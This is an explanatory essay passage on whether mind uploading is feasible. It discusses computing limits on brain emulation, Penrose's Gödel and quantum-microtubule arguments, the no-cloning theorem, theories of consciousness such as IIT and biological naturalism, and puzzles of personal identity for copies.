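Other researchers have found the same limits. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the connections between processors are now the main limits on mammal-sized simulations. If a more detailed model also used only 1 percent of a machine's speed, the nine doublings needed for voltages and currents would become about sixteen. But more detailed neurons do more arithmetic for each spike, so they should use a larger share of that speed.

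Computer memory is a particular problem for an upload. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a spiking model of a human brain would take 8,000 terabytes, and one with voltages and currents 10,000. LineShine has about 13,000, so either would just fit. CerebroSim can save space by storing a short procedure for generating its random synapses, instead of the synapses themselves, and rerunning it whenever a neuron fires. Izhikevich used a similar method. In a test on a small part of the brain, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index cut CerebroSim's memory use by 78 percent. An upload could not regenerate its synapses this way, because they hold what a person has learned, and no short procedure would reproduce them.

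### Finding the right level by experiment

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed finding out how much detail matters by building the most detailed model possible of a small nervous system, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changed. The worm *C. elegans* is small enough for this. Its 302 neurons are about three billionths of the number in a human brain, so by the roadmap's figures, a model that tracked protein concentrations throughout its nervous system would need about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. LineShine's nominal speed is seven times that. The experiment cannot yet be done because nobody has measured how those concentrations vary across the worm's neurons and change as it behaves.

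## Does physics or the theory of computation rule out a copy?

The obstacles discussed so far, in scanning, modelling and computing power, make uploading hard, but some critics argue that it is impossible, because thought is not computable, the brain relies on quantum effects, or the laws of physics forbid copying it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes this possibility seriously, but argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that on questions of principle "it's the Singulatarians who are the scientific conservatives". If the brain is a machine that obeys known laws, sufficiently advanced technology should be able to copy its program, and anyone who denies this needs to name the law that prevents it.

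### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, he showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

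In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not computers, and Roger Penrose later did the same. Suppose a program could prove everything a certain mathematician could ever prove. The mathematician could study the program, construct its sentence G and see that G is true, although the program cannot prove it. So no program can match the mathematician. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

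The argument fails where the mathematician "sees" that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the program is consistent, and therefore that all of his or her own reasoning is, which nobody knows. The logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that seemed secure to him until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

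Aaronson also asks why the program must never make a mistake when no human mathematician has met that standard. People have the same kind of blind spot. Penrose, for example, cannot affirm the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement" without contradicting himself, though anyone else can.

In 2026, AI systems resolved open problems in mathematics, which shows that a program can do outstanding mathematics without any uncomputable process. This does not refute Penrose's argument, which concerns what a program could ever prove.

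### Is the brain computable?

Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist known for his work on brain implants, told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that the brain is not computable and that no engineering could reproduce it. He argued that its most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel added that neurons generate continuous electromagnetic fields, which in turn influence the neurons, and that no digital computer could simulate this interaction.

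Kurzweil answers arguments of this kind with the Church–Turing thesis. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows simple rules, now called a Turing machine. According to the thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church proposed independently, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following explicit rules. In a 2005 chapter that Alan D. Thompson reproduces in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil defends a stronger version, that a Turing machine can solve any problem that human thought can. He reasons that brains consist of matter and energy, which obey natural laws, that mathematics can describe those laws, and that algorithms can simulate the mathematics to any desired precision.

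The last step doesn't always hold. Kurzweil discusses the "busy beaver" function, which is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine of a given size can print before it stops. The function is exactly defined, but no algorithm can compute it for every size. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a case in which the standard equation for waves turns computable starting conditions into an uncomputable result, though their starting conditions were too contrived to occur in nature. The original thesis is about people following rules, so it doesn't establish that every physical system is computable. Kurzweil rightly calls it a conjecture.

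Physics provides better evidence. Aaronson points out that scientists have spent centuries discovering laws that a computer can simulate from given starting conditions, and have never found one that it can't. Penrose's best candidate for an exception combines a theorem that no algorithm can decide whether two four-dimensional spaces have the same basic shape with the speculation that this might matter in a future theory of quantum gravity.

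Nicolelis's evidence does not support his conclusion. The weather also arises from nonlinear interactions that nobody can predict for long, but forecasters simulate it every day. Engineers routinely compute electromagnetic fields, and a simulation does not have to track a continuous quantity more precisely than thermal noise allows. If the brain's fields matter as much as he thinks, an emulation will have to include them, which would require more computation but would not make it impossible.

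### Quantum processing in microtubules

Penrose needed a place in the brain where his uncomputable process could occur. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed microtubules, the hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or "Orch OR". It relies on superposition, which in quantum mechanics is a combination of two different states. Under the theory, many molecules of tubulin, the protein that microtubules are made of, share a superposition until a gravitational effect makes it collapse. Penrose and Hameroff propose that each collapse produces a moment of consciousness and has an outcome that no algorithm can compute.

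Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, give the theory's formula for the time until collapse:

t = ħ/E<sub>G</sub>

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational energy of separating the superposed masses. E<sub>G</sub> rises with the number of tubulins, so a smaller group has to stay in superposition longer before it collapses. A collapse after 25 milliseconds requires about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins, and one after a ten-millionth of a second requires about 10<sup>15</sup>. A brain has about 10<sup>19</sup> tubulins. By the same proportion, even if all of them took part, the superposition would have to last at least 10<sup>−11</sup> seconds.

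Superpositions of large objects normally disappear much sooner, because any collision that depends on which state the object is in destroys them, a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how fast this would happen in the brain. He considered a neuron that is both firing and not firing, which would put about a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once. Each ion undergoes roughly 10<sup>14</sup> disruptive collisions per second, and one collision by any of the ions is enough to destroy the superposition, so it lasts about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. For an electrical disturbance in a microtubule, he got 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long as either superposition.

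Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but reply that Orch OR doesn't involve the microtubule disturbance Tegmark modelled. Tegmark assumed that the disturbance was in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR, each atomic nucleus is displaced by only about its own width, which is about ten million times less. Tegmark's formula makes the decoherence time inversely proportional to this distance, so using the smaller distance alone raises the time to about 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds. Corrections for tubulin's electrical properties raise it further. A third calculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), gave two very different times, depending on whether the microtubule interacts with ions or with dipoles, which are molecules with a positive and a negative end.

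| Estimate | What is in superposition | Decoherence time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| Tegmark | A disturbance in a microtubule | 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin, as in Orch OR | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, shielded by ordered water and a protein gel | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> |
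| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule interacting with ions | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule interacting with dipoles | 10<sup>−16</sup> |

At the smaller distance, the two states in the superposition would be almost identical, because atoms in a warm protein jiggle over distances thousands of times larger than a nucleus. That is why the surroundings disturb the superposition so little, but it also makes it hard to see how the difference between the states could affect a neuron.

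### What the recent experiments measured

Nobody has directly measured how long such a superposition lasts in a microtubule. In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, Echternach (2026) is sympathetic to the theory but calls this measurement a necessary first step and says a link to consciousness is unproven.

Several experiments have instead tested how microtubules respond to ultraviolet light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, predicted that tryptophans in a microtubule can emit collectively, an effect called superradiance. They found that microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the photons they absorbed than free tryptophan or unassembled tubulin did. This fits their prediction,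 but Echternach notes that two reviews from 2026 leave open whether classical physics could explain the signals. The light that microtubules absorb is also hard to measure. Gassab and Craddock (2026), in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, had to estimate and subtract a background, so they reported bounds on the change that assembly causes.

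*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the absorbed energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through the tubulin, and two anaesthetics cut this to between 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. All these distances are shorter than one tubulin unit, which is 8 nanometres long, while Orch OR needs billions of units to share a single quantum state. Ma and Wang interpret related results as a quantum state lasting 10 billionths of a second. But tryptophan normally stays excited for several billionths of a second, and it can remain excited long after any superposition with its neighbours has gone.

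The evidence from animals is about anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then the anaesthetic isoflurane (*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, 2024). With the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright, according to *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the same laboratory. Another group found similar effects in mice. These results suggest that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but they are not evidence of quantum processing, since microtubules also transport materials inside neurons and the drug might work by changing that transport.

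### If the brain were a quantum computer

Uploading would be harder if Penrose and Hameroff were right, but it might still be possible. Kurzweil points out that machines can use quantum effects too. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system, but fully describing 300 two-state particles in superposition takes 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An emulation would therefore probably need a very large quantum computer.

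Penrose's uncomputable collapses would be a bigger obstacle. Even a quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine could with enough time, so the collapses would rule out uploading to any kind of computer that now exists. But if microtubules can use this physics, engineers might learn to build a device that uses it too.

The scan might not need to capture the superpositions. Even by the longest estimate, they last only a tenth of a second, so they cannot store a memory for years. Long-term memories must depend on something more durable, which a scan could in principle record.

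### Copying an exact quantum state

A different argument applies even if the brain does no quantum computing. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Let a quantum bit, or qubit, be in the superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the odds of getting 0 or 1 when someone measures it. A copier that works on ordinary bits turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes act separately on each part of a superposition, so this copier would produce

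α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two independent copies of the qubit would be in the state

α<sup>2</sup>|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β<sup>2</sup>|11⟩

These match only if α or β is zero, which means the qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

The no-cloning theorem still allows a quantum state to be moved. Quantum teleportation recreates an unknown state somewhere else and unavoidably destroys the original. The theorem alone would therefore not forbid moving a mind exactly, and the known methods of recording every synapse destroy the brain anyway. But the receiving machine would have to be a quantum one, because ordinary data cannot hold an unknown quantum state.

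Aaronson uses the theorem in a speculation about free will. Ordinary quantum randomness would not prevent a person from being copied, because physicists can calculate its odds and a computer can imitate it with random numbers. Aaronson therefore looks for events whose odds nobody could know. He suggests that some qubits, which he calls freebits, may have survived from the early universe without leaving a trace that would reveal their state. If a freebit affected an ion channel in a neuron, chaotic brain activity might amplify the effect until it changed a decision. Nobody could have copied the freebit beforehand or measured it without disturbing it, so even with a perfect scanner, nobody could predict the odds of that decision.

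Light left over from the early universe might carry freebits, but Aaronson wonders whether a person deep in a mine, shielded from this light, would lose their freedom. He says he remains sceptical of the idea.

On his blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones suggests how freebits might affect the brain. Van der Waals forces, which attract uncharged molecules to one another, arise from fluctuations in the electromagnetic field, and Jones traces the randomness of molecular motion in cells to the quantum part of these fluctuations. He concludes, "only very tentatively", that uploading is impossible in principle if he and Aaronson are both right. But Jones has identified ordinary quantum randomness, whose statistics physicists know. To link it to freebits, he would also need to show that the fluctuations carry unknown information from the early universe.

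### From the exact state to the person

Copying a person might be possible even if copying a brain's exact state is not. Collisions with water molecules change the exact state of every protein in the brain trillions of times a second. In the chapter that Thompson reproduces, Kurzweil says that he is in a very different quantum state than before he wrote the sentence. If being a particular person required one exact state, nobody would stay the same person for even a billionth of a second.

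Each of these collisions acts like a crude measurement, so the information that makes someone recognisable from one year to the next must survive such measurements. The no-cloning theorem does not prevent copying that kind of information.

Aaronson explores the strongest reply to this with a thought experiment. He imagines an AI that breaks ties between equally good options by tracking a gerbil running around in a box. Engineers could replace the gerbil with a random-number generator, and the AI would still run the same program. In a brain, the source of randomness might be harder to separate from the thinking. A scan fine enough to record everything relevant might then have to measure quantum details, which would change them.

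Aaronson accepts that this is an empirical question and that the smallest details relevant to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than those the theorem makes impossible to copy. Tegmark's calculation suggests that the difference in size is at least fairly large. A single collision destroys any superposition of an ion's position wider than about 0.03 nanometres, whereas an ion channel is about 10 nanometres across and a synapse is larger.

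### Would a copy have to act like the original?

Chaos would soon make even a very good copy diverge from the original, and a better scan would barely delay this. If small differences grew tenfold every second, making the scan a million times more accurate would delay the divergence by only six seconds. Nobody has measured how fast such differences grow in a human brain.

Jones's test, whether an upload predicts what the person will do, can therefore rank a crude model above a perfect copy. Suppose someone orders coffee on 80 percent of mornings and tea on the rest, with chance deciding each time. A perfect copy would have the same habit, but it would order the same drink as the original on only 68 percent of mornings (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A crude model that always ordered coffee would match the original on 80 percent. A fair test would compare how often the copy and the original make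 each choice in many different situations.

Aaronson thinks small disturbances may matter more in brains than in the weather. An extra butterfly might change whether a storm hits Shanghai on a certain day next year, but it would hardly change the probability of a storm that day. In a brain, one neuron close to firing might change the odds of a decision that affects the rest of a person's life. So after some years, a copy and its original might differ in their habits as well as in single choices. These differences would not show that the copy was inaccurate, because the original might also have developed differently if a few molecules had moved another way.

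Some of a person's habits are easy to capture. Aaronson once wrote a program in which people pressed two keys in any order they liked. It used simple patterns in their earlier choices to predict the next key correctly about 70 percent of the time. He concedes that even if freebits exist, a digital imitation based on harmless measurements might fool a person's closest friends and relatives for decades.

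## Would a working emulation be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Even if an emulation convinced someone's closest friends for decades, and its simulated neurons fired in the same patterns as the original's, it would still be unclear whether it was conscious and whether it was the person who had been scanned. A singularity requires neither, but people who hope to survive by uploading need both to be true.

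A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter" to detect this from outside. He also treats whether an emulation would be conscious separately from whether it would be the same person. A molecule-for-molecule twin of you would be conscious, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead.

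### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for substrate independence, the idea that a mind need not be made of neurons, comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*:

1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so your behaviour does not change.
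2. The surgeon continues until only chips are left. The result, which Chalmers calls Robot, behaves just as you would have.
3. Suppose Robot experiences nothing. Then your experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, wiped out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
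5. If it faded, there was a halfway stage, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red, but he sees only a pale pink. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so your experience probably continued throughout, and Robot is conscious.

In a second version, Robot sees blue where you see red. Two stages in the series must then differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeon could install the chips for that tenth as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would change your experience from red to blue and back again, but you would never notice, because your brain would process everything exactly as before. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

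Chalmers presents these as arguments from plausibility, not proofs. John Searle imagined instead that a patient goes blind during the operation and is horrified to hear their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons are firing just as they would have anyway, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the horror. That is a good answer for anyone who thinks beliefs depend on brain activity.

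The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a better objection, which he calls the "audience problem", according to a summary on downes.ca. People who doubt that chips can be conscious have no reason to trust what a half-silicon brain reports about its experience. The design of the experiment guarantees that Joe will report no change, whether or not his experience has faded, so we would learn nothing from performing the operation. Mogensen offers another reply in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*. It assumes that conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure, and he considers the need for this assumption its greatest weakness.

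Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), agree with critics who say that no chip could do everything a neuron does. A neuron has tens of thousands of ion channels, responds to nitric oxide that drifts through its membrane, and undergoes slow internal changes that affect its firing only later. Chalmers had already answered that if silicon can't duplicate a neuron's function, his principle doesn't apply to silicon. This answer defends the principle but doesn't help uploading much, because the argument covers only exact functional duplicates and any practical emulation will leave out some of what neurons do.

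### Simulating a mind and producing one

Searle distinguished simulating a process from producing its effects. For example, simulating a storm doesn't make the computer wet, and simulating a stomach doesn't digest any food. In 1980 he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols, without understanding the language. In another version, which is very like an emulation, the man operates water pipes with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and opens each valve when the matching synapse would act. The system gives correct answers, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood them. He concluded that minds come from the brain's causal powers, which running a program doesn't reproduce, though he allowed that other materials might have the same powers.

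Chalmers accepts that simulated rain isn't wet but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend only on organisation, and a simulation has those. Searle's examples all depend on something more, so they cannot show whether consciousness does too. The water pipes seem unlikely to produce a mind, but so would brain tissue if we didn't already know that it does.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that a simulation's internal states must affect one another as the brain's do, including when someone disturbs them. Matching the brain's outputs is not enough, since a giant table of stored answers could do that too. Nor is it enough that an observer can interpret the computer's states as those of a brain. If consciousness depends on this causal organisation, a machine that has the same organisation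 is conscious, whatever people call it. Kanai and Ma don't claim that every brain simulation would qualify, but they argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to identify what is missing.

### Integrated information theory

One answer comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed and Christof Koch has helped to develop. In IIT, consciousness is a system's power to influence its own states as a whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much of that influence would disappear if the system were cut in two where the cut makes the least difference. If none would disappear, Φ is zero and the system as a whole experiences nothing. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, use this to explain why the cerebral cortex, with its dense feedback connections, supports consciousness, while the cerebellum, which has more neurons but works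 in largely separate modules, does not.

Tononi and Koch apply the same calculation to a computer that runs a perfect emulation. Only the hardware has real causal power, so the calculation considers how the transistors affect one another, not how the simulated neurons do. Each transistor is connected to only a few others, so they suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny units, each with a very low Φ. They compare the emulation to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the computer.

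The objection is to the computer's design, not to silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. This matters for Chalmers's thought experiment, which has two versions. The surgeon can put each chip where the neuron was, or send the neuron's work by radio to an outside computer. Under IIT, the first patient might stay conscious and the second would not, though both would say the same things throughout. Supporters of IIT therefore have to accept that someone like Joe could exist.

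Someone who accepts IIT could still hope to upload into a machine with a physical part for every neuron, wired like the brain. But building such a machine would be much harder than copying a program, and copying is a large part of uploading's appeal. IIT also implies that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a tiny amount of experience, which Tononi and Koch accept but many people find absurd.

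### Does consciousness need life?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trends but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, argues that because some neurons interact directly with metabolism, a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. That requirement adds detail to the model, but it is an objection in principle to conscious emulation only if consciousness needs a real metabolism, in a body that must keep itself alive.

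In invited commentaries on Seth's article, even sympathetic commentators disagreed with him about what makes life special. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general position but thinks he was probably wrong to base it on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by constantly predicting their sensory input. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, an engineer could build them into a machine. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of. Seth's view will be hard to test until its supporters agree on which property of living things matters.

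Pober and Schwitzgebel use astronomy to argue that consciousness probably doesn't depend on our particular chemistry. Scientists in one survey gave a median estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one per billion galaxies, which still gives about a thousand species in the observable universe that plan, communicate and cooperate in complex ways. Some probably have a very different chemistry from ours. Life in clouds of sulphuric acid, for example, might use silicon alongside carbon. The two philosophers then apply to minds the Copernican principle that we shouldn't assume the Earth has a privileged place. We would be suspiciously lucky if only we were conscious, so they suppose that at least 200 of the thousand species are, and they think it would be strange if all 200 shared our chemistry. Sanford (2026),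 in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, gives Schwitzgebel's answer to whether consciousness depends on flesh and blood as "almost certainly no".

This is a reasonable argument against tying consciousness to the chemistry of life on Earth, though it relies on a default assumption that evidence could overturn. It gives little support to uploading. Seth could accept its conclusion, because all of these aliens are alive. Of its two proponents, Pober would assume that present computer chips cannot be conscious until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel would keep an open mind. Both grant that humanlike consciousness, which an upload would need, may require something very like human neurons.

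| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Chips wired together like neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, if it duplicates the brain's functional organisation | Conscious, on the same condition |
| Searle | Running the program is not enough | Conscious only if the chips have the brain's causal powers |
| Tononi and Koch | Not conscious as a person is | Conscious, if the causal structure matches |
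| Seth | Unlikely to be conscious | More plausible, because they are more like a brain |

### What the 2025 experiment found

IIT's best-known rival is global neuronal workspace theory. In that theory, you become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly "ignites" and broadcasts the information to other regions. An accurate emulation would reproduce the broadcast, so this theory is more compatible than IIT with the idea that an upload would be conscious.

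*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories against each other. Supporters of both agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure. Tononi, Koch and Chalmers are co-authors. The team showed pictures to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic field sensors and electrodes inside the skull.

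*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theorists had predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the picture appeared but did not ignite when it disappeared. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. They declined to name a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

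No experiment has yet shown which of these views of emulations is right. Everyone in the 2025 study had a living brain, and the results concern where and when brain activity occurs. Tests that work well on patients don't help either. Doctors can stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. Tononi and Koch report that the complexity fell in every individual tested who had lost consciousness, whether in deep sleep, under anaesthesia or after brain damage. But an accurate emulation of an awake person would produce the same complex response in its simulated cortex, and Tononi and Koch would still say that the computer wasn't conscious.

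### When the original survives

Suppose the emulation is conscious. Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave has his brain scanned without harm. Afterwards, BioDave has Dave's body and DigiDave runs on a computer. Both are conscious and remember Dave's childhood. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and still owns Dave's house, and that DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had destroyed the brain, the computer would have received the same data and run the same program, so it is hard to see why DigiDave would be Dave in this case if he wasn't in the first. It seems to follow that Dave would be dead and a copy would have replaced him.

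The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci pressed this objection in his reply to Chalmers, *Mind uploading* (2014). He argued that if the procedure can leave the original alive, it duplicates people rather than preserving them. All known ways of recording every synapse destroy the brain, so a person uploaded using them would not leave a living original.

Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* adds a case with two computers. If one scan produces two emulations, they have equal claims to be Dave, but they are two people and Dave was one. One solution is that Dave survives only if he has exactly one successor. But then a harmless scan would kill him, since it would leave two successors, and Martians could end your life by secretly copying your brain. Another solution is that Dave survives as whichever successor is most closely connected to him. Dave is then BioDave if BioDave exists, and DigiDave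 otherwise. This gives the answers most people want, but it makes whether DigiDave is Dave depend on what happens to a body somewhere else.

Olson thinks these puzzles stem from a deeper problem. In his view, people are material things, most likely animals, and a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once. A person therefore can't be sent to a computer as information, just as a dog can't be sent by telegraph. Olson also reports a related objection from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who argue that uploading would involve a gap in a person's existence and that material things cannot have such gaps. He says he can't understand their argument for this. A watch that someone takes apart and reassembles seems to be a counterexample, although the watch, unlike an upload, gets its old parts back.

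### Can a mind be moved?

Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and transhumanist who says he would love to be uploaded, thinks the language of uploading hides the problem. The New Atlantis (2010) reported a talk that year in which he picked out three metaphors: the mind is "in" a brain, it can "move", and it is a thing that fits into different containers. According to IEET, he built on this to argue that only something separate from its location can move to another one, as a tennis ball can cross a court because it isn't part of the court. Transhumanists are mostly materialists, who don't believe that the mind is separate from the brain, so he concludes that those who talk of transferring a mind are treating it as a soul.

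They usually reply that the mind is a pattern. In a passage that the physicist Mark Gubrud quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec defines a person as the pattern and process in the head and body, and adds, "The rest is mere jelly." IEET compares the pattern to a gene, whose sequence can last for millions of years while every molecule that carries it is replaced.

The comparison works, but it doesn't show that a person would survive uploading. A gene in two cells is one gene in the same sense that *Moby-Dick* is one book in a million volumes. Olson points out that if people were patterns in this sense, two emulations of Dave would be one person. Yet one emulation could be in pain while the other was not. People also change, as when they fall asleep and wake up, whereas a sequence of words never does. Only a particular instance of the pattern can change or feel pain, and scanning a brain creates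 a new instance.

Hopkins is therefore right that uploading copies a mind rather than moving it. But he needs a further argument to show that a copy isn't enough for survival, because a materialist can give up the word "transfer" and still claim that anyone's survival involves only the right kind of copy.

### Is identity what matters?

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a claim of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be identical to you, because they are not identical to each other. But having two successors hardly seems as bad as having none. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. This continuity is the chain of memories, intentions and character that links you to your later self,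 and it can branch.

Chalmers considers this the best reply to the case of the two Daves. On this view, Dave survives as both, even though he is strictly identical to neither. That leaves it unclear who owns the house. The view is also hard to accept from BioDave's side. If he learns that he will die an hour after the scan, Parfit would consider this about as good as ordinary survival with an hour's memory loss, but BioDave may not find that comforting.

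Gradual replacement avoids many of these problems. If surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout, it is hard to say in which month he died. The same seems true if the process takes hours or minutes, so Chalmers asks why doing it all at once should be different. An opponent can answer that the intermediate stages matter, since a ship whose planks are replaced one by one remains the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is a different ship. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends this distinction by arguing that in gradual replacement, each stage of a person directly brings about the next. Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about both methods because they think gradual replacement raises the same issues.

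Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. However, gradual uploading is less feasible. It would need devices that can replace single neurons in a living brain, such as the tiny robots Kurzweil imagines, while destructive scanning already works on flies.

Philosophers are divided on whether the person would survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38 percent said the person survives and 31 percent said the person dies. In a 2020 follow-up survey about uploading itself, a little over half said the person dies and a little over a quarter said the person survives.

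### What science could settle

Scientists can use ordinary methods to study whether a chip can do everything a neuron does, whether metabolism affects how neurons process information, and whether IIT or its rivals can predict when people are conscious. A theory that kept making correct predictions about brains would deserve some trust when applied to machines. But applying it to an emulation would still require a partly philosophical assumption about which features of the brain made its predictions correct. An emulation would either have experiences or not, even if nobody could find out which.

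The dispute about identity is mainly conceptual. People who disagree about BioDave and DigiDave can agree on where every atom went, what each remembers and what caused those memories, so a better scan or larger experiment would not settle the dispute. Scientists can establish what a procedure would preserve, but the person considering it would still have to decide whether that was enough.

Chalmers expects that if uploading ever works, most people will accept uploads as conscious, and gradual uploading as survival, once their friends and relatives have gone through it and behave normally. He is probably right, but their acceptance would rest on the uploads' behavior, so it would be no better as evidence than Joe's report that the uniforms are bright red.
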